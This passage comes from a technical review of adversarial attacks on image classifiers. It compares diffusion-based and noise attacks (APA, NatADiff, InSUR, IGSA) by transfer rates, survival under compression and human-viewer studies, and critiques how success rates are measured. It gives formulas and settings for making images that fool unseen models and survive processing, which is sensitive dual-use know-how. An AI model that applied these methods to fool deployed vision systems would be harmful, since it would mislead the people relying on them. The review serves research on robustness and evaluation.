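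Jiang and colleagues argue that resemblance and attack success conflict, so a search that optimises both at once tends to gain success by giving up resemblance. Their method, APA, handles these two goals separately, and they call them the attacker's "preferences", borrowing the term "preference alignment" from work that tunes image generators to human taste. APA first trains a small set of extra weights on the photograph alone, until the diffusion model can reproduce the photograph even from a slightly disturbed code. It then adjusts the code to fool a surrogate model. To avoid overfitting to that surrogate, it averages the gradient over estimates of the final image taken at several denoising steps.

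### Querying the victim instead of using a surrogate

The attack that Chen and colleagues published in 2026 uses no surrogate. It reverses the last five of 20 denoising steps, then changes the latent image at the start and after each step, with up to 60 or 120 queries each time. Six rounds thus need at most 360 or 720 queries per photograph. The attacker sees the victim's probabilities but not its gradient, so the most effective version estimates the gradient from q random nudges u_k of size η:

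$$\hat g=\frac{1}{q}\sum_{k=1}^{q}\frac{S(z+\eta u_k)-S(z)}{\eta}\,u_k$$

S is the log-probability of the most likely wrong class. Adding the nudges that raise S and subtracting those that lower it gives a vector that points roughly along the true gradient.

Chen and colleagues tested this attack on 1,000 photographs and eleven victim models. For the other attacks in the table, they averaged the results over surrogate models that differed from the victim. "Runner-up guidance" means that the diffusion model also receives, as a prompt, the name of the wrong class that the victim scores highest.

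| Attack | Accuracy left | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 57.8 |
| DiffAttack | 39.4% | 65.4 |
| ACA | 38.6% | 64.8 |
| APA, approximate gradient | 28.0% | 65.2 |
| APA, full gradient | 17.7% | 72.0 |
| Score queries, up to 720 | 12.1% | 59.6 |
| Score queries with runner-up guidance | 6.1% | 67.4 |

Among the transfer attacks, the strongest version of APA also has the worst FID, so separating the two preferences has not removed the conflict between them. The query attack does better on both measures, but it has the advantage of being able to test hundreds of versions of each photograph on the victim model, while a transfer attack doesn't query that model until the final attempt.

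Another test suggests that the query attack's strength comes mainly from its changes to the latent. With 60 queries per round, these changes alone cut ResNet-50's accuracy to 20.8%, while runner-up guidance alone, which prompts for another class in the last five steps, left it at 85.2%. The latent changes mostly affect fine texture, such as the surface of the ground. An image from a diffusion model can therefore look natural even though its natural-looking content isn't what misleads the victim model.

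### Why a natural picture can carry hidden noise

Collins and colleagues propose an explanation for how a diffusion model produces adversarial images when a victim classifier's gradient guides the sampling. The diffusion model pulls the sample towards realistic images, while the gradient pulls it towards the nearest region that the victim labels as the target. For a standard classifier, that region begins very close to almost any photograph, in what Collins and colleagues call pockets of adversarial samples. The easiest way to satisfy both pulls is for the diffusion model to supply a realistic picture of the true class, which is all that people see, and for a small, noise-like perturbation to mislead the victim.

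Ordinary classifier guidance avoids this problem by using a classifier trained on noisy images. Such training resembles adversarial training, which gives gradients more recognisable structure. An off-the-shelf victim classifier has no such training. Collins and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which guidance from non-robust classifiers typically produced coherent pictures that didn't show the requested class, even though the classifier assigned them to it.

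Collins and colleagues present the explanation as a hypothesis. To support it, they generated images with and without AdvDiff-style guidance and found hardly any visible difference. Part of this similarity comes from their settings, because they applied the guidance only from timestep 200 down, out of the usual 1,000, when the picture's layout is already fixed and little except detail can change. Better evidence is that these images fool other networks much less often than they fool the one that guided them. If the guidance added visible features of the target class, other networks should often respond to those features too.

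### NatADiff

Collins and colleagues designed NatADiff to make the target class visible in the picture. They started from the observation that photographs that models misclassify often contain elements of the wrong class, such as a snowbank that leads a model to classify a school bus as a snowplough. Their attack is meant to generate such pictures.

NatADiff first estimates the clean image x̂₀ at each step and makes several cropped, rotated or otherwise transformed copies 𝒯ᵢ(x̂₀). It averages the surrogate's logits h over the copies before calculating the gradient:

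$$g=\nabla_{x_t}\log\sigma_{\tilde y}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h\big(\mathcal T_i(\hat x_0)\big)\Big)$$

where σ_ỹ converts the average logits into the target's probability. Like the random shifts in activation maximisation, the averaging largely cancels noise that depends on exact pixel positions, while a yellow curve that looks like a banana still raises the score in most copies.

Averaging alone was not enough. Without the nearby pockets, the closest image that satisfies the surrogate may be far away, and the gradient can push the sample towards something that no longer looks like a photograph. NatADiff therefore also asks the diffusion model for a mixture of the classes, using a prompt such as "banana and burger", written y∩ỹ:

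$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)+(1-\mu)\,\omega\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(y)-\epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)\big]+\mu\rho\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(y\cap\tilde y)-\epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)\big]-s\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

Collins and colleagues set ω and ρ to 7.5 and μ to 0.2, so "burger" receives a weight of 6 and "banana and burger" a weight of 1.5. They call this adversarial boundary guidance. During part of the process, the attack repeatedly adds noise and removes it to repair damage to the picture. If the finished image doesn't fool the surrogate, the attack tries again with a larger s, making up to five attempts in total. Generating an image takes about 103 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for PGD and 14 for DiffAttack.

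The attacker also has to choose a target class. One version of NatADiff picks it at random, and the other picks the class whose name is most similar to the true class's name, as measured by CLIP's text embeddings. The second version suits an attacker who doesn't care which error the model makes, because an image of a burger needs fewer changes to be classified as a hot dog than as a piano.

### How well NatADiff images transfer

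Collins and colleagues made 2,000 images for each version and tested them on nine models. The table shows the share of images that each model misclassified when ResNet-50 was the surrogate. The averages in their paper include ResNet-50, but the average in the last column excludes it because testing on the surrogate is a white-box test.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | All nine models | The other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
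| None (photographs) | 5.3% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| PGD | 99.4% | 17.6% | 7.3% |
| Natural Color Fool | 74.8% | 35.0% | 30.0% |
| DiffAttack | 92.5% | 47.2% | 41.6% |
| ACA | 78.8% | 52.9% | 49.6% |
| Classifier guidance, random targets | 99.6% | 39.0% | 31.4% |
| Classifier guidance, similar targets | 99.9% | 45.7% | 38.9% |
| NatADiff, random targets | 96.9% | 56.8% | 51.8% |
| NatADiff, similar targets | 99.3% | 68.2% | 64.3% |

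PGD transfers poorly to other models. Its average falls from 17.6% to 7.3% when the white-box result is excluded, barely above the other models' error rate on unaltered photographs. NatADiff's average falls by only about four points. ViT-H, the largest model in the test, was the hardest to fool, but it still misclassified 45.3% of the NatADiff images with similar targets.

The choice of target matters more than either change to the guidance. With random targets, NatADiff averaged 48.7% over the nine models without the image transformations, 52.1% without the mixed prompt and 56.8% with both. Switching to similar targets added 11.4 points. Much of NatADiff's lead over other attacks therefore comes from aiming for easier errors, since confusing two breeds of dog counts as much as confusing a burger with a banana. Classifier guidance also improved with similar targets, by 6.7 points, but stayed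 well behind NatADiff.

The comparison with photographs also makes attacks that generate images from scratch look more effective than they are, because classifiers misclassify many generated images even without an attack. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues found that ResNet-50 correctly classified only 40% of unattacked Stable Diffusion images made from ImageNet's class names. After they removed names that had led to errors, such as "drake" and "black widow", it classified 72% correctly. NatADiff's success rate includes errors that the models would have made without the attack.

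Classifier guidance allows a rough estimate of this effect for NatADiff. Images made with classifier guidance hardly differ from unguided ones, yet with random targets the eight other models misclassified 31.4% of them. If the models would have misclassified the same share without any attack, NatADiff with similar targets caused errors on about 48% of the images they would otherwise have classified correctly. That is a large share, but smaller than the 64.3% error rate suggests. Confirming the estimate would require the models' error rate on the same prompts without any attack.

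NatADiff images made with ViT-H as the surrogate and random targets averaged 73.2%, the highest figure of all, but Collins and colleagues attribute part of this to visible artefacts. ViT-H separates unrelated classes well, and the diffusion model often failed to produce a convincing image that fooled it.

Collins and colleagues also conclude that NatADiff's images resemble natural errors more closely than those of classifier guidance, based on FID to ImageNet-A. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, this holds for random targets (77.3 vs. 92.4, where lower is closer). The version of NatADiff that transfers best, which uses similar targets, is slightly further from ImageNet-A than classifier guidance (95.9 vs. 92.7). DiffAttack scored 76.8, but it edits photographs, so much of its images' resemblance to other photographs comes from the originals.

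### Do people see the intended class?

An attack that mixes two classes can easily change an image's correct label. When Collins and colleagues raised μ to 0.5, average success with random targets rose from 56.8% to 69.5%. However, some of the resulting images showed both objects and others showed only the target, and the success rate counts the target label as an error even for these images. Collins and colleagues chose μ = 0.2 because they saw no such images at that setting.

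They then checked this setting with 22 people, who each looked at 60 images made with ResNet-50 and said whether each contained the true class, the target class or neither. Participants chose the true class in 91% of cases, the target in 7% and neither in 2%. This is good evidence that most images still show what the prompt asked for, and resembles Song and colleagues' result with generated digits. Collins and colleagues also cite a 10% rate of changed labels for AdvDiff on digits.

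The test was lenient, though. It covered only 148 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, chosen because people recognise them easily. The question named the true class, and it is easier to find a named object than to name it unprompted. There was no separate answer option for pictures that showed both objects. The study also reports one combined figure for random and similar targets, so it doesn't show whether similar targets confuse people more often, although those targets produced the highest success rates.

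It is also harder to show that a classifier is wrong when the target class looks similar to the class in the prompt. A photographed dog's owner can confirm its breed even if the photograph is unclear, but a generated dog has no breed apart from how it looks. Suppose the prompt asks for a husky with a touch of malamute, an ImageNet class that looks much the same, and the classifier answers "malamute". Only the judgement of people who know both breeds could show that this answer is wrong. Collins and colleagues also attacked classifiers of cat and dog breeds. With similar targets and ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a vision transformer misclassified 35.7% of the images, compared with 3.8% of ordinary photographs, but the test with viewers didn't include these images.

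Collins and colleagues point out that an attacker could inspect the images and discard any that no longer showed the intended class. This would help in a real attack, but it doesn't correct the published rates. If 9% of the images no longer showed the intended class and the models' answers for all of them had been counted as errors, removing those errors would lower the average from 68.2% to about 59% of all the images made.

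## Do people notice the change, and do they still see the same object?

An altered photograph passes as an ordinary photograph of the original object only if viewers don't notice the alteration and still see that object. A green-tinted photograph of a dog has obviously been edited, but it still shows a dog. If a seamless edit turns the dog into a cat, the photograph may look real, but a model that answers "cat" is right.

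### Six attacks and 346 viewers

Fazlija and colleagues used their SCOOTER framework to test whether people notice the changes made by six attacks. Three alter colour (hue and saturation shifts, cAdv and Natural Color Fool) and three use diffusion models (DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA). Each of the 346 participants rated 50 images altered by a single attack and 50 unaltered photographs, one at a time and in random order, on a scale from −2 (modified) to +2 (real).

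Participants first had to pass a colour-blindness test with five images, because many of the attacks change colours. They then had to identify the edited photograph in at least five of six pairs. The main part included six attention checks. Some were badly corrupted photographs, and others contained a written instruction to choose a particular rating. The researchers excluded anyone who failed two or more checks.

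These viewers were also more alert than usual. The instructions showed them examples of filters, odd colours and unusually sharp edges, half of the images they rated were altered, and a leaderboard rewarded correct answers. People who come across an altered picture in daily life have no such warning and would probably notice less.

| Attack | Success rate | Average rating, altered | Average rating, unaltered | Gap |
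|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shifts | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

None of the six attacks produced images that passed as unmodified. Natural Color Fool often put strong colours over the whole picture, and cAdv left distinct patches of colour. DiffAttack made some textures unrealistically smooth and damaged written text. AdvPP was the hardest to detect, although it sharpened edges and deformed objects in the background. Participants spent more than eight seconds on each image in the AdvPP and ACA studies, compared with about six in the others.

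### What the equivalence test shows

An ordinary significance test can't show that two sets of images look equally real. If it finds no significant difference, the two sets may really look alike, or the study may have been too small to reveal the difference. Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, in which the attack has to prove itself. Let Δ be the average rating of the unaltered photographs minus that of the altered ones. The test has two null hypotheses:

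$$\Delta<-0.2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta>0.2$$

An attack passes only if the data reject both. To choose the tolerance of 0.2, the researchers repeatedly drew random groups of 50 participants from the three colour studies. In the study that varied most, the average rating of unaltered photographs ranged from 0.75 to 1.11 across the groups. A gap of up to 0.2 could therefore arise just from who took part.

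For all six attacks, the test did not reject the second hypothesis, that the gap is larger than 0.2. This alone doesn't prove that people can tell the images apart, because a very small study would also fail to reject it. But the gaps here run from 1.1 points for AdvPP to 2.7 for Natural Color Fool, or 5 to 14 times the tolerance. Each p-value rounded to 1.000, and the p-values of two opposite one-sided tests at the same boundary add up to 1. A test of the reverse hypothesis, that the gap is at most 0.2, would have given a p-value below 0.001, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

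A seventh attack, a variant of the method that won the 2021 competition, also failed. It builds its images using several surrogate models, without access to the victim model. Its images averaged −0.52, compared with 0.49 for unaltered photographs. All seven attacks would have failed even with a tolerance of one full point.

The choice of victim model and photographs may have made the changes more visible than usual. Fazlija and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which resists pixel noise of up to 4/255, and mostly used photographs that this network classified correctly with high confidence. Both choices probably force an attack to make larger changes. They noticed that cAdv and Natural Color Fool produced stronger colours than in the examples published by the attacks' inventors. They suggest that the robust network required stronger colours, or that the inventors had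 picked flattering examples.

They later ran the same images through four ordinary networks and concluded that their findings do not depend on which network is attacked. That check can't show whether this is true, because the images had been made to fool the robust network. Viewers would have to rate new images made to fool an ordinary network.

### Visibility and success

Attacks that fooled the network more often also tended to look less real. Natural Color Fool had the highest success rate and the largest gap, while AdvPP and the competition variant had the lowest success rates (8.1% and 3.6%) and the smallest gaps. Across the seven attacks, the rank correlation between success rate and gap is 0.82. Fazlija and colleagues write that success and imperceptibility are uncorrelated, but their figures suggest a trade-off. Seven attacks are too few to measure it precisely.

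Some of this pattern may arise because viewers rated only images that had fooled the network. A weak attack succeeds mainly on photographs where a small change is enough, so its few successes tend to look better than its typical attempts.

The trade-off also seems to hold between attacks but not between images from the same attack. Fazlija and colleagues counted how many of the four ordinary networks each image fooled and compared this number with the image's ratings. The rank correlations ranged from −0.16 to 0.08, so an image that fools many networks does not necessarily look especially fake.

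### Can software replace the viewers?

A SCOOTER study costs about £215 per attack. Fazlija and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that handles text and images, could do a first screening for at most about $5. The model received instructions similar to those given to human participants and rated each image separately on the same scale. In the table, a judgement is correct if the model rated an altered image negatively or an unaltered photograph positively.

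| Images | GPT-4o's average rating | Correct judgements | Viewers' average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 1.81 | 95.8% | 0.87 |
| Hue and saturation shifts | −0.91 | 89.1% | −1.06 |
| cAdv | −1.41 | 90.2% | −1.67 |
| Natural Color Fool | −1.50 | 94.7% | −1.69 |
| DiffAttack | −1.51 | 88.7% | −1.39 |
| AdvPP | 0.50 | 29.5% | −0.52 |
| ACA | −0.63 | 61.4% | −1.16 |

GPT-4o detected most images from four of the attacks, so researchers can use it to cheaply screen out obvious failures before paying people to view them. But it rated most AdvPP images as real, while people on average suspected them. An attack that fools GPT-4o may therefore still be noticeable to people. Newer models may do better.

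Automatic quality metrics did worse. Fréchet distance, the type of measure behind the FID scores that many attack papers report, ranked Natural Color Fool best and AdvPP worst, the reverse of the viewers' judgement. However, this comparison is flawed because small samples inflate Fréchet distance, and the sets contained only successful images, about 2,700 for Natural Color Fool and 241 for AdvPP. Kernel distance, which depends much less on sample size, put the hue and saturation shifts and AdvPP first. This was closer to the viewers' ranking, but it still placed Natural Color Fool above ACA and DiffAttack, which viewers found more realistic.

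The researchers also tested 15 metrics that compare each altered image with its original, including LPIPS and SSIM. TOPIQ, a neural network trained to judge image quality, performed best overall. Its rank correlation with viewers' ratings was 0.46 for hue and saturation shifts, 0.27 for DiffAttack and between −0.06 and 0.14 for the other four attacks.

Noise in the ratings explains part of this, since a typical Natural Color Fool image had fewer than two ratings. But AdvPP images had about ten ratings each, and the correlation was still only 0.10. The strong result for LPIPS in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment evidently doesn't hold for single images.

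### How visible is pixel noise?

Pixel noise, an alternative to these attacks, is noticeable to people, at least at the sizes researchers commonly use. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people whether photographs of birds had been altered. Each person judged ten photographs in five versions each, for a total of 50 images. One version was clean, and the others had adversarial noise with L-infinity limits of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

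Participants nearly always missed the weakest noise. They detected noise more than half the time at 4/255 and more than 80% of the time at 8/255. Their misses on the weakest noise show that they were not simply answering "altered" every time, which would have been correct for four-fifths of the images. They probably did better because they could compare several versions of the same bird.

Redgrave and Czajka conclude that noise at 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as a fully successful attack. They also consider weak noise more dangerous in systems with a human operator, who could catch stronger noise. If "natural" strictly means that viewers don't notice anything, the budget must therefore be well below the usual 8/255. The feature-limited attack D2B didn't meet this standard either.

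None of this shows whether viewers still recognise the object. SCOOTER's participants never said what the pictures showed, so its success rates are correct only if the original label still applies. This is least certain for ACA, whose images often show the main object abstractly.

### A glimpse of 63 milliseconds

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether adversarial noise can change what people see. Researchers had assumed for years that it could not. The team showed 38 people images for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by a series of random patterns to interrupt further processing. The participants then chose between two classes, such as "cat" and "dog".

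To make noise that might affect people, the researchers optimised it on ten networks at once. They added a layer to the networks that blurred the outer parts of the image, as the eye does. The noise changed pixel values by up to 32/255. People could see the noise, but it did not generally change which object they saw when they had enough time.

In one of the experiment's two controls, the researchers turned the noise upside down before adding it to the photograph. This preserves the amount and texture of the noise but breaks its relation to the picture. The flipped noise changed the labels from two test networks less than 1.5% of the time. People made more mistakes with the original noise than with the flipped noise. The difference was clear for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes.

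In the other control, neither answer was correct. For example, participants might see an aeroplane with noise that pushed networks towards "dog", and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". In all three groups of images, participants chose the targeted class more often than chance, so the noise did more than make the pictures harder to see.

The effect was small. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, 2023) report an experiment with the same design and number of participants, in which the noise raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with flipped noise. When they ran the cat-and-dog version without a time limit, people made errors on 13.5% of images with the noise and 8.9% of those with flipped noise, so some of the effect may come from noise that covers important details.

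### Small biases without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested weaker noise, from 2/255 to 16/255, with unlimited viewing time. In their most informative experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side. One contained noise that pushed networks towards, say, "cat", and the other noise that pushed them towards "truck". The photograph itself could show something unrelated, such as an omelette. Participants had to choose the more cat-like version in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others.

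People's answers changed with the question, which rules out several simpler explanations. For example, if they had preferred the sharper or cleaner image, they would have chosen the same one whichever question they were answering. On average, they chose the version that matched the noise 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, and the effect grew with the strength of the noise.

At 2/255, people's choices matched the class the noise was designed to suggest 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Those of a neural network not used to make the noise matched 85.3% of the time. People are therefore slightly sensitive to the same patterns, but they usually still recognize the original object. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed single images and asked what they contained, participants made few errors even at 16/255.

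The noise affected people more when it had more visible structure. In another experiment, participants compared noise from a vision transformer with noise from a convolutional network and chose which was more like the target class. They chose the transformer's noise 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. It contained more edges, and people's choices were weakly related to this difference. This fits the explanation that a perturbation affects people more when it contains features they can use.

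### Perturbations that change what people see

Perturbations from adversarially trained networks have a much larger effect. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered photographs using one standard ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained with different L2 budgets. They showed people each image for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect.

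With the network trained at a budget of 3, perturbations with an L2 length of 30 changed about 90% of people's answers. Perturbations of the same length from the standard network had little effect. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with the roughly 11% expected from guessing. Blending in a photograph of the target category, within the same budget, had no clear effect.

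The effect was much the same at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so the short viewing time doesn't explain the result. The effect also didn't depend on the kind of starting photograph. With arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media, people chose the intended category 55% of the time.

Gaziv and colleagues call these perturbations small because random noise of the same length hardly affects recognition and two ImageNet photographs typically lie about 130 apart. But a length of 30 is large for an adversarial attack. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, it changes each pixel value by about 20/255, more than double the common limit of 8/255. Most viewers would probably notice the change, though Gaziv and colleagues did not ask them.

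The nine fixed answers may also exaggerate how clearly people saw the target. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people can often predict which label a machine will give an adversarial image, even one that looks like television static. But people may guess the label without seeing the object. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, argue that people's agreement with the machine comes largely from educated guesses, based on superficial features such as colour and on the few answers available. When they controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement fell almost to chance.

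A participant in Gaziv and colleagues' study could likewise have chosen "crab" as the best of nine poor descriptions. But such guessing can't easily explain why the standard network's perturbations failed under the same conditions, so the robust network must have added something that people associate with the target category.

### When the correct label changes

If a perturbation adds real features of another class, the correct label may change too. Suppose an attack makes a robust network classify 100 altered photographs of dogs as crabs. The usual scoring keeps the original labels and counts 100 errors. If most people now see a crab in 60 of the pictures, the network has made at most 40 errors.

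Elsayed and colleagues responded to this objection to their own experiment by arguing that they had fooled people without changing the true class, because viewers with unlimited time still generally gave the original answer. This argument holds only if people still give the original label when they look carefully. They acknowledged that anyone trying to fool people who have unlimited time would need a better source of correct answers than human judgement.

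Labeling a photograph by what the camera was pointed at is reasonable if the editing is light. But if an edit has replaced every visible sign of a dog with signs of a crab, a classifier that receives only the pixels cannot determine that the camera was pointed at a dog.

Attacks within standard perturbation limits can change what people see in an image. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their most robust CIFAR-10 network with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, and it kept 74% accuracy. From a small study with human viewers, they estimated that people would reach only about 90% on such images, because roughly one in ten no longer fitted its original label. In one example, people no longer agreed that the picture showed a horse.

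If those images are all among the 26% that the network got wrong, more than a third of its apparent errors are not clear errors. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so the figure may be lower for larger photographs, where a small perturbation would have to alter more detail to change what people see. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks...* (2025) reports the same problem for a model that combines several resolutions of an image, where successful attacks at 8/255 "not infrequently" also changed what people saw.

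This makes the usual scoring least fair to the models that come closest to human vision. An attack on a robust network has to add more recognisable features, so some of its successes will be pictures that really have changed class. Attacks that deliberately add visible features of the target class, such as NatADiff, have the same problem, so their success rates are meaningful only if people have labelled the altered images.

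### Why a robust network can't check the labels

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, provide strong evidence against using a robust network instead of paid viewers to check labels, even though such networks respond to features that people can see. They used the image generator BigGAN to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed. For example, one might favour "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

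A participant's answer matched the majority of the other viewers about 85–87% of the time. The four classifiers used to make the pictures matched people only 48.6–51.3% of the time. Their average had to be about 50%, because the two classifiers for each picture always disagreed and exactly one of them matched each human answer. A classifier with human-like judgement could still have scored far above the others, as Reznik and colleagues confirmed in a simulation, but none of the four did.

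Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. Their answers matched those of individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The classifiers that best resisted pixel noise did not match people's answers more closely than the rest.

These results are compatible with those of Gaziv and colleagues, because a robust network's gradient can lead towards features that people recognise even if the network's boundary between two classes differs from people's. The training also differed. Reznik and colleagues tested only networks trained against L-infinity noise, which Gaziv and colleagues had found much less effective at changing people's answers than networks trained against L2 noise. In either case, a robust network's classification of an image as "crab" is not enough to show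 that people would see a crab.

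## Do the attacks survive a new model, image processing and printing?

Most attacks start with a digital image and a model that the attacker can study. The real target may be a different model, and before the image reaches it, a website may compress the image, an app may resize it, or someone may print it and photograph the print. These changes easily damage fine noise. Coarser, natural-looking changes should survive better, but how much better depends on which noise attack researchers compare them with.

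### What compression and resizing remove

JPEG, the usual format for photographs online, divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and represents each block as a sum of wave patterns. It then rounds each pattern's strength to a multiple of a fixed step. At a quality setting of 50, the standard steps for brightness are about 10 for coarse patterns and about 100 for the finest.

Suppose random noise moves each pixel's brightness up or down by 8, on a scale from 0 to 255. This changes the strength of each pattern by about 8. In a smooth part of a photograph, the finest patterns have strengths near zero and still round to zero after a change of 8, so rounding removes that part of the noise. A coarse pattern that rises by 8 usually rounds to the next multiple of 10, so most of the change remains.

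Resizing or blurring an image averages neighbouring pixels. If one pixel rises by 8 and the next falls by 8, their average stays the same, but if both rise by 8, the average also rises by 8. Cropping can shift the image relative to the network's grid. In the four-pixel example of activation maximisation, a shift of one pixel reversed the fine pattern and left the coarse one intact.

*MANI-Pure* (2025) found that common attacks concentrate their noise in high frequencies, the range that these operations damage most. Adversarial noise used to protect privacy can fail for the same reason. In *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System*, Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2022) used low and middle frequencies because JPEG compression weakens high-frequency noise on images shared online. Coarse changes don't always look natural, though. Faint blotches of colour can survive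 compression as well as a natural-looking change such as a repainted wall.

### Noise optimised to survive

*Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Unknown Disturbances via Inverse Gradient Sample* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well attacks withstand image processing. Each attack tried to make a model give ImageNet photographs a chosen wrong label, within an L-infinity limit of 16/255. Most attacks succeeded almost every time on unprocessed images. The table shows how often the attacks still succeeded against a vision transformer after processing. The last column combines resizing, a 5-degree rotation and a change of perspective.

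| Attack | Blur | JPEG at 50% | Rotation by 10° | Combined changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 9.3% | 17.2% | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| MI-FGSM | 67.4% | 79.6% | 30.9% | 2.0% |
| PGD over random transformations | 87.6% | 89.2% | 70.9% | 26.7% |
| IGSA | 92.2% | 91.9% | 85.3% | 27.0% |

MI-FGSM adds momentum to the iterated sign attack, so each step also follows the gradients of earlier steps. The third attack optimises its average success over many randomly transformed copies of the image, as Casper and colleagues did for their patches. IGSA, Zhang and colleagues' own method, searches for the small disturbances that would weaken the attack most and optimises the noise to succeed despite them.

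Zhang and colleagues calculate that IGSA needs about 350 million times fewer samples than random sampling to come equally close to the worst disturbance, but that figure depends on idealised assumptions about the loss. IGSA still had a large advantage in their experiment with strong disturbances, where it succeeded more than 80% of the time with five samples, while attacks that sampled at random reached about 60% with 50.

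Plain PGD looks especially fragile here partly because an attack counts as successful only if the model gives the chosen wrong label. If compression changes the answer to another wrong label, the attack counts as a failure. In Crawford and colleagues' test, which used a different mix of transformations, plain PGD examples nearly always kept their wrong label.

Optimised noise already survives blur and JPEG compression so well that a natural-looking attack could do little better. It survives combined geometric changes less reliably. After these changes, IGSA succeeded on 35.4% of images with VGG19 and 50.8% with ResNet-34, but most of the rates for these two networks are multiples of 1/48, which suggests that the test used only about 48 images. The noise is also easy to see, since its limit is twice the 8/255 that Redgrave and Czajka's participants usually noticed.

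### Transfer, or a harder picture?

An image made to fool one model may fool another because both respond to the same adversarial change. It may also do so because it is blurry, oddly composed or ambiguous, and many models will misclassify such an image without any attack. To tell these causes apart, researchers need to know how often the new model errs on the same images without the attack. They also need to compare attacks at a similar image quality, because a heavily distorted image is harder for any model to classify. Elsayed and colleagues' upside-down noise would also be a useful control.

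Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, built the first of these baselines into their success rate. They studied attacks on images generated from a written description, and required each attack to supply an unattacked version of every image as well. Their success rate is

$$\frac{\text{images with the unattacked version right and the attacked version wrong}}{\text{images with the unattacked version right}}$$

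Suppose a model classifies 60 of 100 unattacked images correctly, and the attack makes it misclassify 30 of those 60. The attack's success rate is 50%, even if the model misclassifies 70 of the 100 attacked images.

The next table gives the results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, averaged over six models. The noise attack is MI-FGSM, applied to a generated image. SD-NAE adjusts the numbers that represent the text prompt inside the diffusion model. InSUR, Hu and colleagues' own method, estimates the finished image at each denoising step and uses that estimate to guide the attack. LPIPS measures the distance between the attacked and unattacked versions.

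| Attack | All errors | Success rate | Success rate, broad categories | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (MI-FGSM) | 66.6% | 41.5% | 22.8% | 0.201 |
| AdvDiff | 12.7% | 4.9% | 1.8% | 0.046 |
| SD-NAE | 62.9% | 47.4% | 31.8% | 0.457 |
| VENOM | 65.5% | 34.4% | 34.9% | 0.023 |
| InSUR | 84.9% | 62.0% | 47.9% | 0.031 |

The baseline makes a large difference. The models misclassified 65.5% of VENOM's images, but the attack succeeded on only 34.4% of those they classified correctly without it. These figures imply that the models misclassified roughly half of the unattacked versions. VENOM and the noise attack look about equally strong by total errors, but the noise attack caused errors on more of the images that models could otherwise classify. The NatADiff study had no such baseline.

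The fourth column comes from a separate test that counts an error only if the predicted class is outside the image's broad category, such as "fish" or "boat". Mistaking a great white shark for a tiger shark doesn't count. The noise attack's success rate fell by almost half under this rule, so many of its errors were confusions between similar classes.

SD-NAE's success is harder to interpret because it changes the picture much more than the other attacks. Hu and colleagues observed that its images sometimes drift from the description, so a new label may be correct. A second model cannot reliably check for this. Hu and colleagues found that CLIP's score for how well images matched their descriptions depended on whether the surrogate was a vision transformer, the design that this CLIP model also used. They suspect that the attacks partly transferred to CLIP.

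These averages include ResNet-50, the surrogate. Without it, InSUR's average success rate on broad categories falls from 47.9% to 38.1%. Among the remaining models, the rate ranges from 55.8% on ResNet-152, a close relative of the surrogate, to 24.6% on Swin, a vision transformer.

In a smaller test, Hu and colleagues built images against a CLIP model based on ResNet-50 and asked other models whether each showed a police car, ambulance, taxi or school bus. InSUR succeeded 97.5% of the time on the CLIP model, 22.2% on LLaVA-1.5 and 35.1% on Qwen2.5-VL, two older open models that answer questions about images. Judging by the rates, the test probably used about 40 images per model, so the percentages are rough, but the drop is too large to be chance.

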